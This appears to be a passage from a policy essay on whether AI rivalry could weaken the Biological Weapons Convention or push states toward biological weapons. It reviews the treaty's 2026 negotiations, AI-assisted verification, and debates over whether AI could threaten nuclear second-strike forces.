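The low usefulness of biological weapons is a weaker restraint than it seems, because governments compare each weapon with the alternatives. Cross suggested in 2021 that nations probably saw no use for large biological attacks because advanced conventional weapons are so devastating. That reason applies to a government that has such weapons and trusts them to work. If a rival's AI could find or defeat them, biological weapons would look better by comparison without having improved. Cross does not draw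 this inference. A government in that position still might not start a biological weapons program, because other responses would compete for the same money.

Cross and Carus consider whether the security dilemma, in which states arm out of fear of each other, explains past programs, and they find little evidence that it does. In their view, poorly sourced reports of German work did more to justify the American program in the Second World War than to cause it. But they also write that the Allies organized their programs so that they could retaliate if Germany used biological weapons. Fear of an enemy evidently played some part, though nobody can say how much.

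Their more recent test involves Russia, which has spent a decade accusing the United States and others of running biological weapons programs. No country is known to have started a program in response, but most governments rejected the accusations and so had little reason to fear the alleged programs. This test and the German case both concern fear of an enemy's biological weapons. In the indirect route, a government would turn to biological weapons in response to a different threat, a rival's lead in AI. Cross and Carus do not examine that response, so their evidence counts against it only indirectly, through what it suggests about the weapons' appeal.

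Their warning about determinism still applies to careless versions of the indirect route. Anyone who assumes that AI will frighten governments into choosing biological weapons has ignored the advisers, budgets and diplomatic consequences that decide most such questions. The historical record suggests that most governments would choose something else.

### What secrecy does to the count

Cross and Carus rely heavily on the claim that biological weapons programs have not become more common, but by their own account, intelligence services could easily miss an increase. They report that a former director of the US National Intelligence Council described the failure to assess the Soviet program accurately as the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War. Cross adds that Western agencies also failed to identify and characterize programs in Iraq, Rhodesia, South Africa and Chile.

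An unchanged count of programs may be only modest evidence that no government has started a new one. Suppose intelligence services had a 20 percent chance of detecting any one small new program, and three governments started programs. The services would miss all three about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

The number of states that the United States accuses of having biological weapons programs can rise without any state starting a new one. In 2021, Cross wrote that the United States attributed an offensive program only to North Korea and listed Russia among three countries whose activities raised concerns. By 2025, the State Department was accusing Russia of maintaining a program inherited from the Soviet Union. If the department is right, the 2021 count left out a program that had existed for decades.

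Secrecy can also make the count too high. Of the 44 countries in Carus's earlier study, 21 probably never went beyond considering a program. Paxton cites Poor Toulabi's argument that weak definitions and credulity about sources have led researchers to significantly overestimate the number of programs. Secrecy weakens Cross and Carus's evidence about recent trends, but because it can distort the count in either direction, it doesn't show that there are more programs than they believe. It also weakens their evidence about motives because, as they acknowledge, outsiders rarely know why a government started a program. Their claim that large-scale use has been rare is more secure, because a large attack would be hard to hide.

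### The difficulty of running a secret program

A government that decided to go ahead might still fail to produce a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection that access to technology is not the main barrier. A program needs specialists in several fields who learn by working together, and managers who let them share what they learn. Secrecy makes this harder. To avoid detection, managers split the work among separate teams and restrict contact between them, so knowledge does not spread and problems go unnoticed.

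Iraq's program had ample money and foreign technical help but achieved little in two decades, partly because political leaders interfered in technical decisions. The American program had scientists from major universities, but according to its former staff they needed about 20 years to learn the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that took five years to produce a weapon designed at an institute in Russia. The plant had extensive written instructions, but its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them. They needed three more years to adapt the process to local conditions.

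Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence is more about whether programs succeed than whether leaders order them. Iraq's leaders persisted for two decades despite poor results. Organizational obstacles deter a government only if it knows about them, and she believes officials have obscured them by repeatedly calling biological weapons easy to make. In a 1999 memo, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group had noticed these weapons because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda was not a government, but the leaders of a frightened state could also underestimate the difficulty. She therefore wants governments to publicize the obstacles.

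Her account of shared knowledge also suggests that reviving a closed program would be harder than it looks. A team knows things that no single member knows, and much of this knowledge disappears when the team breaks up. A government that reopened an old weapons institute might recover its buildings and files but would have to relearn much of the work. Even a program that never closed could face long delays when expanding to new sites, as the Soviet program did in Kazakhstan.

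## The case that AI rivalry would weaken the treaty first

A government that doesn't want biological weapons can still damage the treaty that bans them. It can hide its defensive research, accuse a rival of violations it can't prove, or block a decision in Geneva because the rival supports it. According to the third view of AI rivalry, such damage is more likely than a deliberate decision to rearm and would probably come first.

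A weaker treaty could raise the risk of a pandemic even if no government decided to revive a weapons program. Governments that distrust each other may do more secret work on contagious organisms in the name of defense, and any laboratory that holds such organisms can have an accident. A government that already runs a weapons program would have less to fear from expanding it, and one tempted to start a program in a later crisis would face less scrutiny.

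Writers on the BWC have described most of these dangers, but they usually blame old quarrels or the war in Ukraine, so extending their arguments to AI is largely an inference. The view also assumes that the treaty restrains governments. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings since 2006, gives the treaty a major part of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Cross and Carus give more of the credit to the weapons' low usefulness, and if they are right, a weaker treaty would do less harm.

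### A treaty with little machinery

Lucas Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls the BWC "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". In the 1990s its parties began negotiating a legally binding verification protocol in a body called the Ad Hoc Group. In 2001 the United States announced that it could not accept anything the group might produce. Because the group worked by consensus, the talks stopped, although a number of delegates wanted to continue, as Guthrie recalls in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

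American administrations of both parties kept to that position. In 2009 the Obama administration presented a new biological weapons strategy without reopening the talks, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Obama Bioweapons Strategy Skirts Verification Protocol* (2009). The United States (2021) later said it had re-examined the protocol and still thought such a regime would not be an effective way to assure compliance. It would accept binding measures only if they gave reasonable confidence that other states were obeying Articles I and II, but it was willing to support practical, nonbinding measures.

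The need for consensus also hampers the treaty's routine business. Since 2022 Russia has objected to the way observers take part in the annual Meeting of States Parties, which has kept the parties from adopting rules of procedure. Without rules they can't hold a substantive meeting. As of December 2025, according to CBW Events, they had not properly discussed the budget, the recruitment of new members or the secretariat's annual report since the 2022 Review Conference.

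The treaty's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, started in 2006 with three people, and in 2022 the parties agreed to add a fourth. The OPCW, its counterpart for chemical weapons, employs about 500. At the December 2025 session, an intern edited the draft report live on the screen. The unit has no mandate to check the annual declarations it receives.

Article XIII also lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of the Convention", have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council. Each government judges for itself whether events qualify, so one could cite a rival's lead in AI, even though that is not obviously related to biological weapons. No party has ever withdrawn, and a government that wanted a secret weapon would have little reason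 to, since leaving would advertise its intentions. The Soviet Union stayed in the treaty while running a secret biological weapons program. A wave of formal withdrawals is therefore one of the less likely ways AI rivalry could damage the BWC.

### Why defense can look like offense

Inspectors alone would not solve the problem. Tristan Volpe, in his chapter for the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, explains the "dead zone" of arms control by two properties of a technology: how closely it is integrated into both the civilian and the military economy, and how easily an observer can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones. Biotechnology is closely integrated into both economies, and its military and civilian uses look alike. Inspectors would have to examine a laboratory closely to learn anything, but because the same equipment and skills are so widely used, this would expose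 commercial and military secrets unrelated to weapons. Governments therefore tend to refuse inspections thorough enough to detect cheating, and weaker inspections might miss it.

AI rivalry could make this worse because, as laboratories come to rely on advanced AI models, an inspection may also expose software that a rival would like to copy. Volpe does not make this point about AI. He does not regard the dead zone as hopeless, and looks for lessons in less conventional forms of arms control that governments have used for similar technologies.

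This ambiguity affects defensive research most. The treaty's test of purpose, which diplomats call the general purpose criterion, has the advantage of covering organisms and toxins nobody has discovered yet, but outsiders can't observe a purpose. In September 2001 American journalists revealed that the United States had secretly tested a copy of a Soviet biological munition and built a small production plant to learn what an enemy might do. American officials considered the projects defensive and had not declared them to the treaty's other parties. The State Department would hardly have accepted the same explanation from Russia or Iran.

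AI could start such a cycle. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the current BWC negotiations, opened the August 2026 session by mentioning reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. A defense ministry that fears how a rival might use this ability has legitimate reasons to study the danger and to do so in secret. The rival sees a closed military laboratory and responds with one of its own. Neither government wants a weapon, but both acquire staff, organisms and experience that would make a later weapons program easier.

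This is the same security dilemma that Malet and his co-author described in the Cold War, with AI added. The ministry's fear concerns what AI can do in biology, so this is only partly an example of the indirect route. Rivalry over AI in general would contribute by making each side more willing to assume the worst. The American complaints about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions show that the suspicion exists, but not that competition over AI has increased it.

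### The laboratories in Ukraine

Russia has used accusations under the treaty as propaganda. For years the US Defense Department had paid for work at public health and veterinary laboratories in Ukraine, under a program that began by securing materials left over from Soviet weapons. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia claimed that these laboratories were developing biological weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine. Fluegel describes Russia's claims as disinformation.

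Russia took its claims through the treaty's own procedures. In September 2022 the parties held a formal consultative meeting at its request and reached no agreement. Russia then lodged a complaint with the Security Council under Article VI, which no party had done before. Only China joined Russia in voting for its draft resolution, which would have set up an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

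Cross and Carus observe that no state is known to have armed itself because of these claims. This fits the view that the claims harm the treaty rather than lead states to rearm. Russia used the BWC's strongest procedure to pursue a case that most governments did not believe. The next government to file a complaint, perhaps with good evidence, will have to persuade a Council that may regard it as another complaint of the same kind. The dispute also continues in the negotiations. CBW Events reports that in August 2026 Russia was still pressing the parties to consider its proposal that governments declare their military laboratories overseas. The proposal might pass for an ordinary transparency measure if it came from a different government.

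AI had no part in any of this. The claims grew out of Russia's hostility to the United States and Ukraine. They suggest what a government might do in a bitter contest over AI, but a war of conquest is a stronger motive than a technology race.

### The negotiations in 2026

The BWC's parties have nearly finished four years of work but could still lose all of it. In 2022 they created a Working Group with a mandate to find "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures" (quoted in United Nations, 2026). The group's draft report would create one mechanism for scientific advice and another for international cooperation and assistance. It would also have the next Review Conference set up a new group on compliance and verification. That group would only discuss verification, so the treaty would not get inspectors in the near future even if the parties adopted the whole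 report.

The parties had hoped to finish by the end of 2025, but that December's session ended with about half the draft agreed. In February 2026 the share agreed formally or informally rose from about 60 to 75 percent, according to *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). By the end of the August 17–21 session it had reached 93.5 percent, according to Guthrie's *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026).

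Success is further off than these percentages suggest. Meyer warned in February that the remaining text might be the hardest. Governments can also withdraw their agreement to any paragraph until all of them adopt the whole text. On the first day of the August session, several delegations refused to confirm wording they had accepted in informal talks, and Meyer sent everyone home early to "think about if they want to be serious".

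The main disputes have different origins, as the table shows.

| Dispute | Positions | How old it is |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Some want only legally binding measures and others a mixture; the United States wants to limit discussion to Articles I and II, but many delegations want broader coverage | Contentious for about a quarter of a century |
| Trade in biological materials and equipment | Importing countries want to be able to challenge export denials; exporting countries want to keep control of their decisions | Decades |
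| Decision-making | Some want consensus in every new body; others fear that this hands each state a veto | Also an issue when the protocol talks ended in 2001 |
| Observers and donors | Russia objects to observers addressing meetings; the United States objects to money from donors that are not parties, such as the EU | Russia's objection has blocked annual meetings since 2022; the American one looks like a recent change of policy |
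| The Tianjin guidelines on biosecurity | The United States proposed deleting the reference to them; China, which had wanted the group to "endorse" them, would go no lower than "acknowledge" | Arose over wording in the current draft |

Guthrie attributes none of these disputes to competition over AI. The trade dispute stems from Article X, which obliges parties to cooperate in the peaceful use of biology. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, note that without a protocol each state interprets that duty for itself. The argument over the Tianjin guidelines comes closest to Chinese-American rivalry, but it was about a single sentence. The August mention of AI, Meyer's remark about designing viruses, concerns the direct route. David Stiefel and Gabrielle Essix, in NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), likewise attribute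 the pressure on the treaty to scientific advances and the treaty's long-standing institutional limits.

The most persistent objectors are not the countries leading in AI, either. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that raised objections in recent sessions. Ministers from the two countries met a week before the August session and agreed to cooperate more fully in several forums, including the BWC. The negotiations are therefore good evidence that hostile relations can hold up the treaty, but not that AI rivalry is doing so.

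The meetings also offer some evidence that rivals can still compromise. On the last day in August, both Iran and the United States asked for more time to consider a text on confidence-building measures. Meyer joked that "we can have agreement between USA and Iran". That afternoon the parties agreed on the entire section.

The Working Group's last session runs from December 7 to 11, 2026, according to *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention tenth session*, a notice from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The annual meeting follows from December 14 to 16 and must set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told the August session that he was optimistic, but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and the parties would be back where they were in 2021.

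Guthrie notes that diplomats often settle their last differences only at the deadline, though some negotiations have failed because too much was left for the final days. If the talks fail, he expects many governments to be unwilling to pay for another four years of them, and it is hard to see what the Review Conference could achieve. A few delegates have already wondered privately about moving the work to another forum, most obviously the 1925 Geneva Protocol. The ban itself would remain in force even if the talks failed. If the parties adopt the report, the Review Conference will still have to act on it, and Meyer wants some measures to take effect there at once because the following conference is not due until 2032.

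### Where the diplomats' time goes

AI rivalry has obstructed a different negotiation in the same city. On November 21, 2026, a UN conference in Geneva on conventional weapons, which also works by consensus, ended with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, without committing anyone to binding rules. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and that both countries want more freedom to develop such weapons. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that Israel also indicated it would oppose binding rules.

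The obstruction might not carry over to the BWC. Governments resist rules on autonomous weapons because they openly want to build them, but no government openly wants biological weapons. AI rivalry could more plausibly weaken the treaty by competing for diplomats' attention. Meyer, who has to bring the BWC talks to a close in December, also represents Brazil in the autonomous weapons talks, where Brazil was one of seven countries that proposed negotiating a rulebook. Some BWC delegations consist of one person most of the time and can't follow several small groups at once. CBW Events expected the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference to take up much of many delegates' time in the spring of 2026. As AI adds more meetings, including the new dialogue between the United States and China, governments may leave the BWC to junior officials. The damage would be slow and hard to measure.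 Guthrie noticed in February that routine changes of posting had already left only a handful of people in the room who understood how scientific advice works.

### The landmine treaty as a precedent

In 2025 five countries that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans antipersonnel landmines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did so in June, Finland in July and Poland in August, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026. These countries had complied with the treaty, which had a strong humanitarian reputation, but they left within months of deciding that their security required it. Their withdrawal suggests that a norm may not hold when governments become frightened.

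But a minefield can slow an invading army at a known border, so the five governments could explain to their voters what they would gain by leaving the mine treaty. They would have much more trouble explaining the benefit of a biological weapon. Mines also deter partly because the enemy knows about them, so leaving the treaty openly did not weaken their defense. A government that left the BWC would only draw attention to work it wanted to conceal.

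The Ottawa Convention never bound Russia, which has used mines heavily in Ukraine. According to WGCU, countries frustrated by the delays of consensus had moved the negotiations outside the UN process. The resulting treaty was stronger but did not include the major military powers. The BWC does include Russia, China and the United States, so a neighbor of Russia that wanted to leave the BWC would have to argue that Russia was cheating, rather than that Russia had never joined.

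Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025, yet all five countries stayed in the BWC. Facing the same threat, these governments dropped bans on weapons they considered useful but kept the ban on biological weapons, which they didn't consider useful. This supports Cross and Carus's view that usefulness matters more than stigma, though it also fits Bentley's view that biological weapons are especially repugnant. AI had little to do with the withdrawals, which the five governments made because they feared a conventional invasion like the one in Ukraine.

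### Using AI to monitor the treaty

AI might also strengthen the BWC. On September 23, 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise after a quarter century of American reluctance. Russia called the idea "brilliant", and Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?* raised the possibility of the two countries working together on verification despite the war in Ukraine.

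The most practical proposals would use AI to check and prepare declarations rather than to inspect buildings. An article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review describes how software could compare a government's annual declaration with publications, commercial data and other open sources in many languages, and identify omissions or contradictions that somebody could then ask the government about. AI could also make declarations easier to prepare, which might help the many parties that don't submit one. Fluegel suggests that the United States could supply such tools to poorer countries, which would help fulfill the treaty's promise of cooperation and appeal to an administration that wants to export American AI. He thinks the speech is valuable mainly as a political signal, and says that no BWC expert expects AI to close the verification gap alone.

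Little has followed, and the White House published no plan. On December 15, 2025, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke at a side event during the annual BWC meeting. Russia had cut the meeting to a single day by blocking the agenda. UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), the flyer for the event, lists "What exactly is AI?" among the topics. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by a specialist who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, reports that DiNanno suggested AI could help with declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and improve the screening of DNA orders. He did not mention verification until his last paragraph, and he did not connect it with AI. The speakers avoided questions from someone at a nongovernmental organization about how AI could be made ready for verification and how it would keep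 people's confidence.

Guthrie's accounts of the February and August 2026 sessions describe American objections to particular wording on verification, but no American plan for an AI system. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, James Lewis (2026) dismisses calls for a related idea, an international agreement to control the use of AI to create biological weapons, as "disconnected from reality".

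A monitoring system would also have to deal with false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose software screened 10,000 laboratories, of which five belonged to weapons programs. If it flagged 90 percent of those five and only 1 percent of the rest, it would produce about 100 false alarms and four or five correct ones. Because weapons programs are so rare, even a small error rate would produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Developers would have few confirmed programs to train the software on, and a government hiding a program would learn which signs triggered an alarm. Experts could review the alarms in private, but when tensions were high, a government might prefer to publish the ones that embarrassed its rival.

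The data themselves may be unreliable. The Trench's *Evidence Poisoning* (2026) observes that information warfare has accompanied the chemical attacks, poisonings and biological weapons accusations of the past 15 years, as one side calls the evidence fake and the other defends it. Generative AI makes these disputes harder to resolve. Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt* warns that fabrication is becoming easier and detection harder in research that uses openly available material. A government could plant false documents to incriminate a rival, or dismiss genuine ones as AI-generated.

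Rivalry over AI weakens the case for AI monitoring in a more basic way. If American companies built the system, China and Russia would have reason to suspect that it overlooked American laboratories or gathered intelligence on theirs, and the United States would have the same reason to distrust a Chinese system. Several governments could instead each run their own software on shared data and compare the results. This would be a modest form of verification, but no government would have to trust a rival's model.

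### Making violations costly

Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane propose a broader strategy in the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection. They think that the best way to stop small groups from making biological weapons is to deny them materials and expertise. States have too many resources for that to work reliably, so other governments have to influence what they want. Their strategy has three parts:

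- Transparency makes it harder for a government to hide a program and easier for an innocent one to reassure its neighbors.
- Attribution is the ability to establish who was responsible for a biological attack or other misuse.
- Accountability means that a government expects to pay a price, political or economic, for developing or using the weapons.

Each part depends on the others. A government may have little fear of exposure if nobody would punish it, and the threat of punishment won't deter it if nobody can prove what it did. As a rough illustration, suppose a government sees a 50 percent chance that others will discover its program, the same chance that they will believe the evidence if they do, and the same chance that they will then act. It would expect a one-in-eight chance of being punished.

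Other contributors to the collection support the strategy with reservations. Clarisse Bertherat and her co-authors argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient to reduce arms racing. Gregory Lewis argues that it is also necessary but not sufficient to prevent proliferation, and he considers attribution only a partial deterrent. Amanda Moodie Muldowney expects that building an accountability regime with real force would take long and deliberate effort. She adds that attribution burdens the victim and the international community as well as the violator.

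The strategy applies to the indirect route better than most measures against biological risk do, because it targets a government's reasons for wanting a weapon, whether or not its scientists use AI. But rivalry would hamper all three parts of the strategy. Governments that fear espionage disclose less. Evidence from a rival's intelligence service convinces fewer people, particularly when anyone can claim it is fabricated. Accountability may suffer most, since complaints under Article VI go to the Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia can each veto action against themselves or a friendly state. Like-minded governments could avoid the veto by agreeing on sanctions in advance and applying them without the Council, but countries outside the group might see the sanctions as one side's tool in the wider rivalry.

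## Whether AI threatens nuclear retaliation

A government whose nuclear weapons still protect it has little reason to look for a replacement. The argument that states would start new biological weapons programs in peacetime therefore depends most on leaders losing trust in their nuclear deterrent. AI could destroy that trust by helping a rival defeat their secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. It could also weaken that trust just by making leaders think a rival might soon be able to do so.

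Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former technology official at the White House, think nuclear deterrence will probably survive. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, they describe three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could find and destroy the other side's weapons, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or intercept the remaining missiles after launch.

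Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that by the mid-2030s a country with a large lead in AI could make such an attack practical. His argument requires no new physics, since radar satellites and space-based interceptors already exist as technologies or designs. They have cost too much to deploy in the necessary numbers, but he thinks AI could make them cheap.

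Pimpale says in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that only the United States and China could plausibly attempt an AI-enabled counterforce strike. He treats Russia, which has no significant AI industry, only as a potential target, and considers North Korea much weaker than the three largest nuclear powers. These are also the two countries the State Department accuses of running biological weapons programs.

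### Finding submarines

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that AI could create a "transparent ocean" in which missile submarines can no longer hide. At present they are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation, so radar can't detect them underwater. Sound travels farther, but the ocean distorts it, and modern submarines are very quiet compared with their surroundings. They sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other.

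AI could help detect submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors. It might compare sonar recordings with the slight disturbance a steel hull makes in the local magnetic field, and with satellite radar images of a wake on the surface. Pimpale would add satellites that measure depth with pulses of light. In clear weather, these might detect a submarine within 200 meters of the surface. Satellites would detect each submarine only briefly, so underwater drones would then have to follow it.

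Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, doubts that better software can overcome these difficulties. Algorithms can extract only so much information from noisy data, and a defender can make the data worse by jamming sensors or broadcasting recordings of submarines as decoys. New sensors also help the defender, who can install and maintain them more easily near home than an enemy can off a hostile coast. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in protected waters called bastions, and Clark and Walton say both countries have lined these waters with networks of fixed and mobile sensors. Stefanick expects the submarines of all three major nuclear powers to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

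Sanchez (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*. Of the technologies he examined, including quantum and space-based sensors, only AI processing of passive sonar improved detection, and he calls that improvement evolutionary. If he is right, the satellites in Pimpale's plan would do little to help find submarines. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), a more pessimistic forecast for the 2050s, suggests that the task of countering detection "may be insuperable".

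The danger also depends on whose submarines are being hunted, by whom and where (Cote 2019). American submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean. Soviet submarines were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy was at times quite good at tracking them between the 1960s and the 1980s. According to Stefanick, the Navy had 96 attack submarines, which hunt other submarines, in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, but only 50 in 2022.

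### Finding missile trucks

Russia and China also keep nuclear missiles on trucks that can hide in tunnels or under bridges and move between hiding places. It is easier to imagine AI helping to find these missiles than those at sea. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and it could train software to recognize the trucks using photographs from parades in Beijing. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) notes that a truck also needs guard vehicles and usually a separate crew for the warhead. They all have to communicate, which gives an enemy more to detect.

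An attacker can target a truck without watching it continuously by bombarding the whole area the truck could have reached. If a truck travels at 40 kilometers an hour and the attacker last saw it 30 minutes ago, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometers, an area of about 1,260 square kilometers. If AI cut the delay to five minutes, the area would shrink to about 35 square kilometers. Driving faster would help the defender, since doubling the truck's speed would force the attacker to cover four times the area.

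Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that a defender doesn't need advanced AI to respond. It can hang nets over roads, build decoys or make its trucks faster. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald modeled how an attacker might combine space-based radar with other sensors, and found that simple changes in how a country operates its mobile missiles can easily keep them safe today. *Hide and Seek*, an MIT doctoral thesis, also found that cheap countermeasures work against space-based radar.

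Pimpale answers that the attacker could strike in peacetime. Russia and China normally keep their missile trucks in garrisons at known locations, where nets over distant roads don't protect them, so the attacker would have to search only for the few submarines at sea. But the attacker would first need enough satellites and interceptors, and a rival that noticed them might disperse its trucks. Pimpale suggests that the attacker could disguise weapons in orbit as something harmless, such as a data center, but the plan would then depend on keeping a very large deployment secret.

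### Disabling command and intercepting missiles

The United States commands its nuclear forces through more than 150 separate systems, from radars to airborne command posts. AI might help an attacker locate the mobile ones, but cyberattack is the more plausible danger and the hardest to assess. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack could delay a country's response while other weapons reached their targets. Pimpale likewise doubts that hackers could take over a warning system outright, but thinks AI could help them confuse it or slow it down.

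Some command bunkers lie 700 meters underground, and knowing their location doesn't help an attacker that can't destroy them. Governments can also arrange for retaliation after their leaders are dead. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order a nuclear response, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack destroyed the national leadership. An attacker also can't test malware on the real network without appearing to start a war.

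These safeguards can themselves be dangerous. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that threatened governments might let more people order a launch or build automatic launch systems like the Soviet one. Either measure would strengthen deterrence but make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely.

Missile defense would have to stop whatever survived the first strike. A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and it can release decoys that cost much less than interceptors. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success, according to Pimpale. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it would have about a 96 percent chance of stopping each one, assuming independent shots. But it could engage only 11 missiles, and its chance of stopping all 11 would be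 about 63 percent. Missile defense would therefore threaten a small arsenal much sooner than a large one. Winter-Levy says Washington is discussing a system, at a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years, that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but could not stop Russia's.

Pimpale thinks AI could make a much larger system affordable, with about 100,000 interceptors in space. Missile defense has been a losing investment because stopping a missile costs more than building one. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, stopping a missile would cost less than building one. He argues that much of the cost of aerospace hardware comes from design, testing and paperwork. A satellite component that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars'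 worth of parts.

His numbers don't fully support this conclusion. He forecasts that AI could cut costs about tenfold, which would bring the $10 million interceptor down only to the price of the missile, but his example requires a hundredfold cut. At the two launch companies whose accounts he examined, research and administration were roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the savings would have to come from production, which includes welding and raw materials as well as office work.

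Even a perfect defense against ballistic missiles might not prevent nuclear retaliation. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, and a desperate government could try to smuggle a bomb into an enemy's territory.

### Where the two sides disagree

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a sudden advance in AI could leave a country temporarily exposed, and Pimpale accepts that the exposed country could respond. They disagree about whether the advance or the response would be faster. Winter-Levy focuses on how quickly AI progress becomes a military advantage compared with how quickly other states adapt. He says that missile defenses take years to develop, and that rivals could see large projects like these or networks of underwater sensors being built and respond. Software is an exception, because a government could suddenly get much better at interpreting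 intelligence it already collected, and its rivals might never know.

Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. He expects that during that time the country would overcome countermeasures faster than its rival could invent new ones. This is plausible for countermeasures that depend on research, but less so for nets and decoys, because a defender can make more of them without inventing anything.

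Other countermeasures take much longer. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class missile submarine, which the United States began building in 2020 and plans to finish in 2031. If AI greatly accelerated science, an adversary might find a way to defeat such a submarine before it entered service. An attacker would face similar delays in building its own satellites and interceptors, unless AI shortened construction for the attacker alone, which is close to what Pimpale's scenario assumes.

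They also disagree about how certain an attacker must be. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think an attacker would want to be almost 100 percent sure of destroying every submarine, truck and silo in an operation it could never rehearse. Pimpale's attacker can tolerate more failures because its missile defenses would intercept missiles fired by the surviving launchers. AI may also give an attacker more reason for doubt. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, RAND scholar Edward Geist thinks AI may work as a "fog of war machine" that helps governments deceive each other.

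American strategists also disagree about whether destroying most of an enemy's nuclear arsenal is worthwhile if some of it survives, and AI can't settle that disagreement. The dominant academic view is that destroying 90 percent achieves little, since the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the attacker. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US government policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

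### A simple condition for deterrence

Deterrence holds as long as

p × C > B

where p is the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation, C is what retaliation would cost the attacker, and B is what the attacker would gain. With B = 100 and C = 1,000, deterrence holds until p falls below 0.1. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a fuller version in which the attacker gains only if the strike succeeds and also has to pay for the strike. With the same numbers and a free strike, the threshold is about 0.09, so the simple version is close enough.

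A threshold of 0.1 is harder to reach than it sounds because the attacker must succeed against every hidden weapon. The table assumes that any surviving weapon will be used to retaliate and that each attack succeeds or fails independently.

| Hidden weapons | Approximate success rate needed against each to bring p down to 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 4 | 97.4% |
| 10 | 99.0% |
| 50 | 99.8% |

Assuming that each submarine would have to be detected separately may make deterrence look more secure than it is. One breakthrough in sonar could expose a whole fleet at once, so an attacker would need one success rather than many.

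Missile defense can change the expected damage if retaliation occurs (C) as well as the probability of retaliation (p). If interceptors cut C from 1,000 to 300, the attacker could accept a one-in-three chance of retaliation. This is why cheap interceptors matter so much in Pimpale's scenario, even if they let some missiles through.

No president is likely to start a nuclear war based on this formula. Winter-Levy notes that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders doubted the public would tolerate an attack and did not want to be the aggressor. Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could weaken this restraint by reducing expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands.

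### Why fear may come first

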